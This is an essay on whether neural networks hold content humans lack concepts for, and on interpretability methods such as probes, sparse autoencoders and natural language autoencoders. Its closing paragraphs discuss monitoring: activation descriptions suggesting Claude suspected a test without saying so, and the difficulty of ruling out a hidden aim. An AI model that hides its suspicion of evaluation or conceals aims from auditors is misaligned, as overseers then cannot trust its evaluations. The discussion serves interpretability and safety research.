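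The philosopher Fred Dretske used the word "digital" in a different sense from the ordinary one. For Dretske, a state carries the information that a leaf is green in digital form if it carries no other information about the leaf, except what follows from its being green. A digital photograph also shows the leaf's shape and exact shade, so it carries the information in analogue form. A classifier that reduces the photograph to the label "green" converts the information to digital form. Some philosophers think that beliefs carry information in digital form, while perceptions carry it in analogue form. But the label alone doesn't show that the classifier has a concept, since a coin sorter can separate quarters from other coins without having a concept of a quarter.

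Humphreys held that output of this kind can be evidence but not testimony. When a colleague says that a tissue sample is malignant, the listener can accept the claim because both of them have the concept of malignancy. Someone who sees a red light on a machine has to infer what it indicates, because the light makes no claim. A forester does the same when inferring a dry summer from narrow tree rings.

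This reasoning requires no knowledge of what the machine's internal states stand for. Suppose the light comes on for 80 percent of malignant samples and 10 percent of benign ones, and one sample in five is malignant. In a batch of 100, it will come on for about 16 malignant samples and 8 benign ones. A sample that sets it off therefore has about a two in three chance of being malignant.

McDowell's main objection to non-conceptual content was that only a state with conceptual content can be a reason for a belief. Heck rejects this for perception, and also doubts that experience generally becomes a reason only when people think *about* it. With an instrument, however, people normally do think about the state. The doctor's reason is that the light is on and that it is usually right, and both of these are ordinary beliefs. McDowell's objection therefore does little to weaken Humphreys's claim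 about evidence. But the doctor learns only about malignancy, a category people already had. If the light also tracks something that nobody has a concept of, the doctor can't learn what it is from this reasoning.

Chatbots make the line between evidence and testimony harder to see because their output is in sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. Humphreys's distinction doesn't depend on so strong a claim, since a sentence can have meaning without being testimony. The sentence "My luggage is lost" in a phrasebook has a meaning, but it isn't testimony that anyone's luggage is lost.

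### Below the level of concepts

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described what he called the subsymbolic level, which lies above nerve cells but below concepts such as coffee. He thought that exact laws of thinking would apply to activations at this level, and that rules stated in ordinary concepts would be approximations. In one example, he took a pattern of activity for a cup of coffee and subtracted the pattern for an empty cup. The remainder included a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would have left a different remainder, so no single pattern stood for coffee in every context. Each piece of the pattern is smaller than the concept of coffee, but anyone can understand it, so content below the level of concepts can still be understandable to humans.

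Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, draw on Smolensky when they call the processing in neural networks "sub-categorical". A network gets from its input to its output by changing numbers, not by logical steps that preserve the concepts people use to describe them. They think this freedom from those concepts explains the network's success, because it makes many more states available. They add that people can generally interpret only the first and last layers. That now looks too strong, since researchers have found the circles that a network uses for addition and the physical constants in SciNet's middle units.

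Hooker and Hooker imagine that Newton had failed to deduce the law of gravity but had a network trained on astronomical data. By comparing its internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably have obtained numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. Newton could not have used this version of gravity, although the network could. They then imagine a Martian who is perfectly comfortable with the hundreds of pages, and ask whether the Martian has an interpretable model.

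Interpretability, like opacity, depends on the knower. But the example does not show that humans cannot understand the network's content, because people can write the same law in one line: the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. Newton would have had trouble with the form of the representation. Other subjects may have no one-line version, but this would have to be shown case by case.

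Adrian Cussins made the most direct connection between non-conceptual content and neural networks in *The Connectionist Construction of Concepts* (1990). He explained the content of experience in terms of the perceiver's abilities. A fielder running to catch a ball perceives a place she can reach in time, and she can do this without thinking about speeds or angles. Content of this kind succeeds or fails rather than being true or false like a full thought. Cussins believed that networks of simple units were a natural mechanism for it.

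His account fits some machines better than others. AlphaZero's internal states guide its moves, so we can describe what they enable it to do. A tumour classifier only labels pictures of tumours, and an account based on its abilities would do little to explain what one of its middle units represents.

### From a machine's lack to a human limit

It is tempting to think that if a machine has no concept of what it detects, people can't have one either. The study of vision provides a clear counterexample. In David Marr's theory of sight, the visual system finds edges by looking for zero-crossings. Suppose the brightness along a line is

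10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30.

The steps between neighbouring brightness values are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2 and 0, and the changes between those steps are 2, 6, 0, −6 and −2. These changes pass through zero where the brightness is 20, in the middle of the edge. This is a zero-crossing, a concept that Marr had and that a reader who has followed the subtraction now has too. Most people have never heard of zero-crossings, but if Marr was right, their visual systems represent them all the time.

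The definition of non-conceptual content concerns only the concepts of whoever is in the state. It refers to the concepts that *would* specify the content, which suggests that someone could have them. The stronger content view doesn't change this. Peacocke used concepts to describe his filled-in space, even though the space is not composed of them.

A machine's lack of concepts is therefore no evidence that people could never grasp its content. The interface problem might be evidence of this, but it would also arise for a machine that had concepts.

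On the other side, Adina Roskies and others argue that people acquire concepts such as red from experiences that do not yet involve those concepts. Otherwise a child would need the concept of red before having the experience that teaches it, so the concept would have to be innate. If they are right, learning normally starts with content without concepts.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider how people might learn from a machine whose categories they lack. They imagine a town where lifespans are falling for no known reason. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It gives some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances. People have no word for what these share, but they know that it is a category, and Cappelen and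 Dever think they might learn it from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's ideas.

Examples alone may not be enough. If every case has ten properties that are either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible cases, and twenty labelled examples leave 2¹⁰⁰⁴ ways to sort the rest into two groups. Learners must guess which groupings are natural, and their guesses may not match how the machine groups cases. They can, however, show the machine as many new cases as they like. After all 1,024, they would know exactly which cases belong but might still not know what makes a case belong. Cappelen and Dever allow that people could get stuck at this point.

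Cappelen and Dever's harder example is a system that redesigns its own way of making maps until its maps mix distance, time and politics in a geometry nobody uses. Here people could not even assume that the system is sorting things into categories. They suggest two ways forward, bridging and integration.

Bridging means finding human content that is similar to the machine's, overlaps with it or serves the same function. A description of a painting shares only some of the painting's content. "I am in pain" doesn't mean exactly the same thing as "ouch", but a listener can usually treat them as equivalent without trouble.

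Integration means acquiring the machine's content, perhaps by coining a word for it, such as "gloobish". Anyone can define "gloobish" as "has whatever feature makes the red light flash", but that definition doesn't let people say anything new. Cappelen and Dever want the word to mean the feature itself, with the machine used only to pick out which feature that is. They are unsure whether people can defer to a machine in this way, since deference may involve respecting someone who knows more. The same question applies to the words that Hewitt and colleagues coined for machine concepts.

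Cappelen and Dever conclude that AI systems could have alien contents and that people could still find ways to communicate with them. Eklund starts from their work and separates two questions that could have quite different answers: whether AI systems really use language, and how their meanings, if they have any, relate to human ones.

### Attributing content without a human model

Whether people can borrow a machine's meaning depends on what gives its states meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think this depends partly on the system's surroundings and history, and they warn against looking only inside the machine. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit turns down Lucie's mortgage application because it has given her a score of 550. The bank shows her every calculation, but when she asks what an output of 13,483 from one unit in the middle of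 the network means, nobody can tell her. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for meaning in such numbers to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable, when its value comes from what people do with it.

Philosophers have worked out this idea mostly for people. According to one explanation, Jones's visual experience represents a snake because his ancestors lived among dangerous snakes and those who could recognize them had an advantage. SmartCredit has no ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the general pattern of the explanation and dropping the details that apply only to humans. A history of training, for instance, might partly fill the role of evolution. They call this anthropocentric abstraction. It can go too far, since a theory that required only *some* relation to the outside world would explain nothing. In a later paper, they imagine someone who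 insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because for rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. An unfamiliar account of meaning still has to explain why the facts it picks out would produce meaning.

Cappelen and Dever choose among the remaining theories by adapting a principle from Timothy Williamson, who holds that the right theory of meaning is the one on which the speaker knows the most. They prefer the theory that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge, since people attribute content to AI systems to learn from them.

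That is sensible for a credit score, but it could prejudge Humphreys's question. People generally learn more from contents they can grasp, so the principle will tend to assign familiar contents even to a machine that has foreign ones. The book also deals mainly with outputs, such as "high risk", and leaves inner states for later. SmartCredit's output is tied to a human category because it trained on scores that human credit assessors produced, but the unit that Lucie pointed to has no comparable tie.

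Chalmers proposes to describe inner states with propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is so. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the content is a goal or only a prediction. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess".

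Chalmers's generalized attitudes are much broader than human attitudes, though they may sound like a return to the human model. They do not require a mind, so a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. Their contents don't need sentence structure either, so a mouse's map-like sense of its surroundings counts. McDowell would object to some of this, because he thinks states below the level of the whole person have only "as if" content. Chalmers can reply that such descriptions still help to explain and predict what a system does.

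Chalmers also allows for contents that no human language can express, and suggests that a log might need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly. For experiences too rich for words, he mentions describing them mathematically or giving the interpreter the experience. The paint chips show how these differ. A camera's three numbers for red 27 identify the shade very precisely, but hardly anyone could imagine the colour from them. Someone looking at the chip sees the colour but may be unable to recognize it a minute later.

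### What understanding such a state would involve

We can call samples "gloobish" if they activate the hypothetical direction in a tumour classifier that matched no category in pathology. Pathologists might try to understand this direction by finding out what it varies with, what it does, or how to recognize it themselves.

Many theories of content start from what a state varies with. If a unit becomes active mainly when there are cats, that is a reason to think it represents cats. But most states vary with several things at once, as the coin sorter responded to washers as well as quarters. Pathologists can also check only for things they can already identify. They might find that gloobish samples tend to come from older patients and contain more blood vessels. These discoveries are useful, but pathologists could list many such familiar correlates without yet grasping the property.

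Researchers can also change the direction and observe the effect. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to predict the state of the board from the network's activations, then altered the activations for a black piece on one square so that the probe classified it as white. The network's next moves were consistent with the altered board, so it was using the information as well as encoding it.

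But the effects may be narrower than they first appear. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. However, it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". Pathologists might also have a complete account of how the gloobish direction affects the classifier's labels and still not know what matters about the tissue.

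The third possibility is a trained eye for gloobish samples, like the one Stuart's radiologist has for tumours. Bermúdez and Arnon Cahen have an explanation for this kind of know-how, which includes riding a bicycle. It counts as knowledge because the person's states represent something, but the person can't put it into words because the content of those states is non-conceptual. A trained eye comes closest to having the machine's representation, but it is also the hardest to verify, because the pathologist might have agreed with the classifier on every sample so far while using a different cue.

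The three kinds of understanding support one another. Someone with a trained eye can suggest what to measure, and changing the direction can show whether the classifier uses the measured property. The first two kinds alone would be enough for predicting the classifier's behaviour, but thinking about the tissue would require more.

*Concepts at the Interface* (Shea 2024) helps to explain what the trained eye adds. Shea argues that a concept links general reasoning to more specialized systems, such as those for vision and movement, whose representations need not consist of concepts. A pathologist who can recognize gloobish tissue and has a word for it can ask whether gloobish tumours grow faster, or whether dogs get them. Evans required concepts to allow this kind of recombination. If she can still recognize the tissue a month later, she also meets Kelly's condition. Some philosophers would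 also require her to justify calling a sample gloobish. She could say only that it looks gloobish, just as many people could justify calling something green only by saying that it looks green.

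## What this means for interpreting neural networks

Pathologists who wanted to understand a single unnamed direction in a tumour classifier could spend months on it. Researchers who study language models have tens of thousands of directions to interpret in one layer, so they leave most of the work to other language models. Human concepts enter this work at several points, and a feature that nobody has a concept of could be missed at any of them.

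### One interpretation from start to finish

Suppose researchers suspect that a language model represents Texas. They feed it a large collection of texts and record the activations of one layer, which gives them a few thousand numbers for each token. Then they look for a direction in these numbers that might represent something. They don't need any concepts to record the activations, and some methods of finding directions don't require any either.

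Next, researchers collect the passages that activate the direction most and write a label for it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one protocol for this. Researchers take 50,000 fragments of web text, rescale the activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10, and keep the 20 fragments with the highest activations. They show five of these to GPT-4 and ask when the direction is active. If the fragments mention Houston, Dallas and the Alamo, the label might be "Texas". This step introduces human concepts, if earlier steps haven't already, because GPT-4 learned its words from people.

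To test the label, the researchers give it to another language model along with ten other fragments, five that activate the direction strongly and five picked at random. This model predicts the activation on each token, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Finally, researchers change the direction and watch the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as its benchmark for this step. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model output "Austin". When Lindsey's team suppressed this feature and put in one for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the experiment could have shown it.

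The researchers could tell that this result was a success only because they knew that Sacramento is the capital of California. If the feature had been unnamed, they could have seen that the answer changed, but not whether the change was right.

### Starting from a concept or from the activations

To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, such as Texas, collect passages that mention it and passages that don't, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart from the network's activations alone. The classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a direction and b is a constant, and it labels a passage "Texas" if the result is above zero. The concept activation vectors described earlier work the same way, and both methods are limited to concepts that researchers have examples of. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the concept, but the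 network may not use that information.

A sparse autoencoder proposes features first and leaves the naming for later. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and z holds the strength of each feature, with many more features than x has numbers. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this loss as small as possible on average:

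‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret any of the directions.

The loss can even favour the wrong features. In the earlier example of three features in two units, an image with wheels and feathers had the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one direction per feature can rebuild these exactly by giving wheels and feathers a strength of 1 each. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. But an autoencoder with a spare feature could give it the direction (0.5, 0.87) and rebuild the activations with that feature alone, for a loss of 0.1. It would have learned a feature for "wheels with feathers"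 that the network doesn't have, which is an artefact in Buckner's sense.

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives an error of 1.5, the explained variance is 0.85. Any description built from the autoencoder's features then leaves out 15 percent of the variation, which may be noise or may contain features the autoencoder missed. Explained variance also doesn't measure how much a feature affects the model's behavior, so a rare feature that determines whether a model refuses a dangerous request might hardly change the score.

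In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also found the right features. They made artificial activations of 100 numbers each by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but the best design recovered only 43 percent of the true directions. The other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. People are probably less likely to have noticed and named rare patterns, so this method may be most likely to miss the unfamiliar features that matter for Humphreys's argument.

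### Scoring a label

An expert in Kim, Lee and colleagues' study *DECODE* (2026) examined a feature in Google's model Gemma that seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state". A second feature responded only to "state". Labelling the first feature "words beginning with 'sta'" would leave out the exception.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores labels with four passages in which a feature is active and four in which it is not. A language model reads the label and decides which passages match. If r₁ is the share of active passages it accepts and r₂ the share of inactive ones it rejects, the score is

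2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

The judge accepts all four active passages, so r₁ is 1. If the four inactive passages are about cooking and contain no "sta" words, the judge rejects them all and the label scores 1. If two of them contain "state", the judge wrongly accepts those two, r₂ falls to 0.5, and the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. With the useless label "English text", the judge would accept every passage and the score would be 0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a benchmark that instead measures the share of correct answers, which would give "English text" 0.5 on these eight passages.

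The "sta" label can therefore look perfect or mediocre depending on which inactive passages are used to test it, and passages picked at random will seldom contain the problem word, "state". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder passages for each feature, in which that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For the "sta" feature, these could well include passages with "state".

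### How a plausible label can be wrong

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the explanation of a unit can depend on which texts supply its top examples. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of these labels. Suppose a feature responds to any number followed by a unit of measurement. In a collection of recipes, its top examples would be amounts of flour and sugar, and the label "baking quantities" would work on other recipes but fail on medical records. Researchers can catch this error by drawing the examples and the tests from different sources.

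A feature's top examples can also mislead because they show only where it is strongest. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore has a language model predict how strongly each document activates the feature, from not at all to the highest band. A label that fits only the strongest cases would score worse on this test.

Another test is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their explanations. One feature was labeled as responding to web development instructions, but text written to fit that label didn't activate it. The feature responded to something much narrower, code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word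 "Hates" in film titles.

High scores don't rule out such mistakes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored over 0.9 even though new passages written to match the labels never activated the features. For three of the eight, the problem may be the passages, which began immediately with the text meant to trigger the feature. Other features responded reliably to new passages and looked easy to interpret, but their labels scored 0.6 or less. A low score is therefore poor evidence that people can't understand a feature.

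Chen found that a program can pass one common test without reading the label. In this test, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, the strongest activation was usually in the exact centre. Answering "yes" whenever the central token was marked was correct 97.9 percent of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. When Chen placed the uncertain marks at random, the rule was still correct 88 percent of the time.

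The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the central mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. The labels may be accurate, but a high score on this test is weak evidence that they are. Shuffling the labels is a better check. On passages that Chen cut at random points, a scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label.

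### How many features get accurate labels

Kim and colleagues gave three interpretability experts about two hours each to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for one layer of Gemma. The experts judged 45 to 51 percent of the features well explained and classified another 43 to 46 percent as responding to mixed examples with no coherent pattern.

These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their judgements sorted the rest. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1 against a reference set that one of the researchers made with Claude's help, while the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set consisted largely of difficult cases, so the classifier probably did better on easier ones. Each expert put only 16 to 25 features in the "no pattern" category by hand.

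That category is the interesting one for Humphreys's question. A feature that grouped things in a way no human category does would look like noise to an expert reading its top examples, so the expert would put it in that category with the real noise. The study can't show whether such features exist, but it shows where researchers might look for them. They could start with the features that seem incoherent and check which ones the model's performance depends on.

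Korznikov and colleagues raise doubts about the well-explained half too. They built autoencoders in which either the directions or the rules for when features become active were random, or nearly so. These scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did almost as well on other standard tests. If random directions can be labeled almost as well as trained ones, a good label is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

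The comparison is less damning for the version that kept the directions only near their random starting points, because that version could still learn a good deal. Training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to where it started. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.02.

### Translating activations into sentences

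Some researchers at Anthropic have tried to explain activations without a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapted two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, uses that description to approximate the activation. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. On three Claude models, the explained variance reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations missed 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the originals.

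Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they count a description as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". This standard doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries Claude had written, then penalizing it for drifting from the style of those summaries.

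The garbled runs suggest that two machines can exchange more information about an activation in a private code than in ordinary prose. This isn't yet evidence that the information is beyond human understanding, since ordinary text also becomes unreadable when compressed. In the finished system, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information the descriptions carry seems to be ordinary meaning.

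The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does. The description of Claude's activation at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the line that ends with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

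The individual claims that verbalizers make when they describe a model's activations in words are unreliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four verbalizers that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of their claims. When a similar system that they trained processed a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, its description used the name Kristopher Ellis. Even so, a language model that read only the released verbalizers' descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. An unsupported claim could also accurately describe what the model being interpreted expects to come next, so the share of claims that are wrong about the activation may be smaller.

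Šekrst and Geld explain how descriptions can be both useful and false. A reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that supports this explanation. The true account of an activation did better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with fluent versions of itself in which one to four claims had been changed, it did better only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent.

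A verbalizer can also leave out true content because it doesn't help with reconstruction. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The best guess has an average squared error of 2. Adding "horizontal" to the description leaves only left and right, but guessing "right" then has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which still averages 2. The verbalizer therefore isn't rewarded for including the word, even though it is true and informative.

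Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, may have seen the same thing in practice. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that a description might leave out something useful because it isn't in the activation, because it doesn't help to rebuild the activation, or because the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to report it. Better training could fix the last two. When they briefly rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, the descriptions became more accurate, but doing this throughout training had made them vague.

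Translating a model's activations into words can reveal content as well as lose it. Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, usually identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention that some content may be "unverbalizable". From outside, this would look the same as content the verbalizer had failed to report, so the missing 20 to 40 percent doesn't show how much of a network's content is unverbalizable.

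### Old problems about concepts

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that detecting concepts in a network raises difficulties philosophers already knew about. A concept's extension is the set of things that fall under it. Its meaning includes its relations to other concepts, for example that cats are animals and usually have four legs. Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn some of these relations. But researchers identify a network's concepts from a limited set of examples, which covers only part of a concept's extension, and many different meanings are compatible with that part.

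Network dissection found a unit for "airplane" in a network trained to recognize scenes such as hangars. Räz points out that where people see a plane, the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Quine described the same difficulty in translation. A translator who hears a stranger say a word as a rabbit runs past can't be sure whether the word means the rabbit or some part of it. More example images help only if they include tubes that are not planes, or planes that are not shiny.

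Räz's other objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who noted that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one isn't on it. Network dissection chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so it returns the closest match even when the network uses something else. A probe tests for only one concept. Automated labels are limited in practice to concepts that fit in a short description, even though the language model that produces them can write anything. A foreign concept would not be among the options for any of these methods, so researchers would see either a familiar concept that roughly fits or a feature with no pattern.

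Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial data in which people have labelled the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. This should help distinguish planes from tubes. It won't help with concepts people lack, and Räz sets aside content that people can't grasp. The argument therefore supports caution about *which* concept a network has learned, but not the stronger claim that networks have concepts people can't understand.

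Researchers can remove some of the uncertainty by changing the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a description fits a network if every permitted change to the network has the effect that the matching change to the description predicts. One of their examples is a small network that takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the answers are "yes" and "no", which disagree. If researchers replace the activations for the first answer with those from a run in which the first pair did not match, both answers should be "no", and the network should report that they agree.

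Even then, researchers have some choice in how they describe the circuit. They could use the variables "the first pair match" and "the two answers agree", and work out from those whether the second pair match. Both descriptions can be causally accurate, and which one researchers arrive at depends on the changes they treat as basic. Similarly, they can't use the switch from Austin to Sacramento to distinguish "Texas" from "the state whose capital is Austin". They might be able to if they repeated the switch with a question about the state's governor or its neighbours.

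### How complete an interpretation can be

Researchers disagree about how fully they should expect to understand neural networks. In late 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to partial methods it could test on practical problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued around the same time that full understanding was still worth aiming for.

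Two results give some reason to hope for full explanations. Researchers almost completely described the network that adds numbers using circles. In the easier version of Korznikov and colleagues' test, where all the directions were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9 percent of them. But that design was given the number of features and the number active at once, which nobody knows for a real network.

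Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that some of the opacity in how networks learn may be impossible to remove. Learning depends sensitively on a network's random starting weights and its training data, and each update affects the ones that follow. Removing these properties would change how networks learn. But their argument is about the learning process, and the addition network shows that researchers can describe a finished network before they can explain why training produced it.

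Partial explanations are often enough to find the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. Many of the individual claims in such descriptions are false, but the descriptions only had to serve as a hint in Duede's sense, which the researchers then confirmed in the training data.

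Showing that a model does *not* have a hidden aim is much harder, because the explanation might leave that aim out. In one safety test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Claude's written reasoning than in the descriptions of its activations, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Written reasoning isn't enough on its own either. On seven other evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5 percent of cases that Claude suspected a test, but Claude never said so. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden aim therefore needs a much more complete explanation than an engineer looking for a bug.
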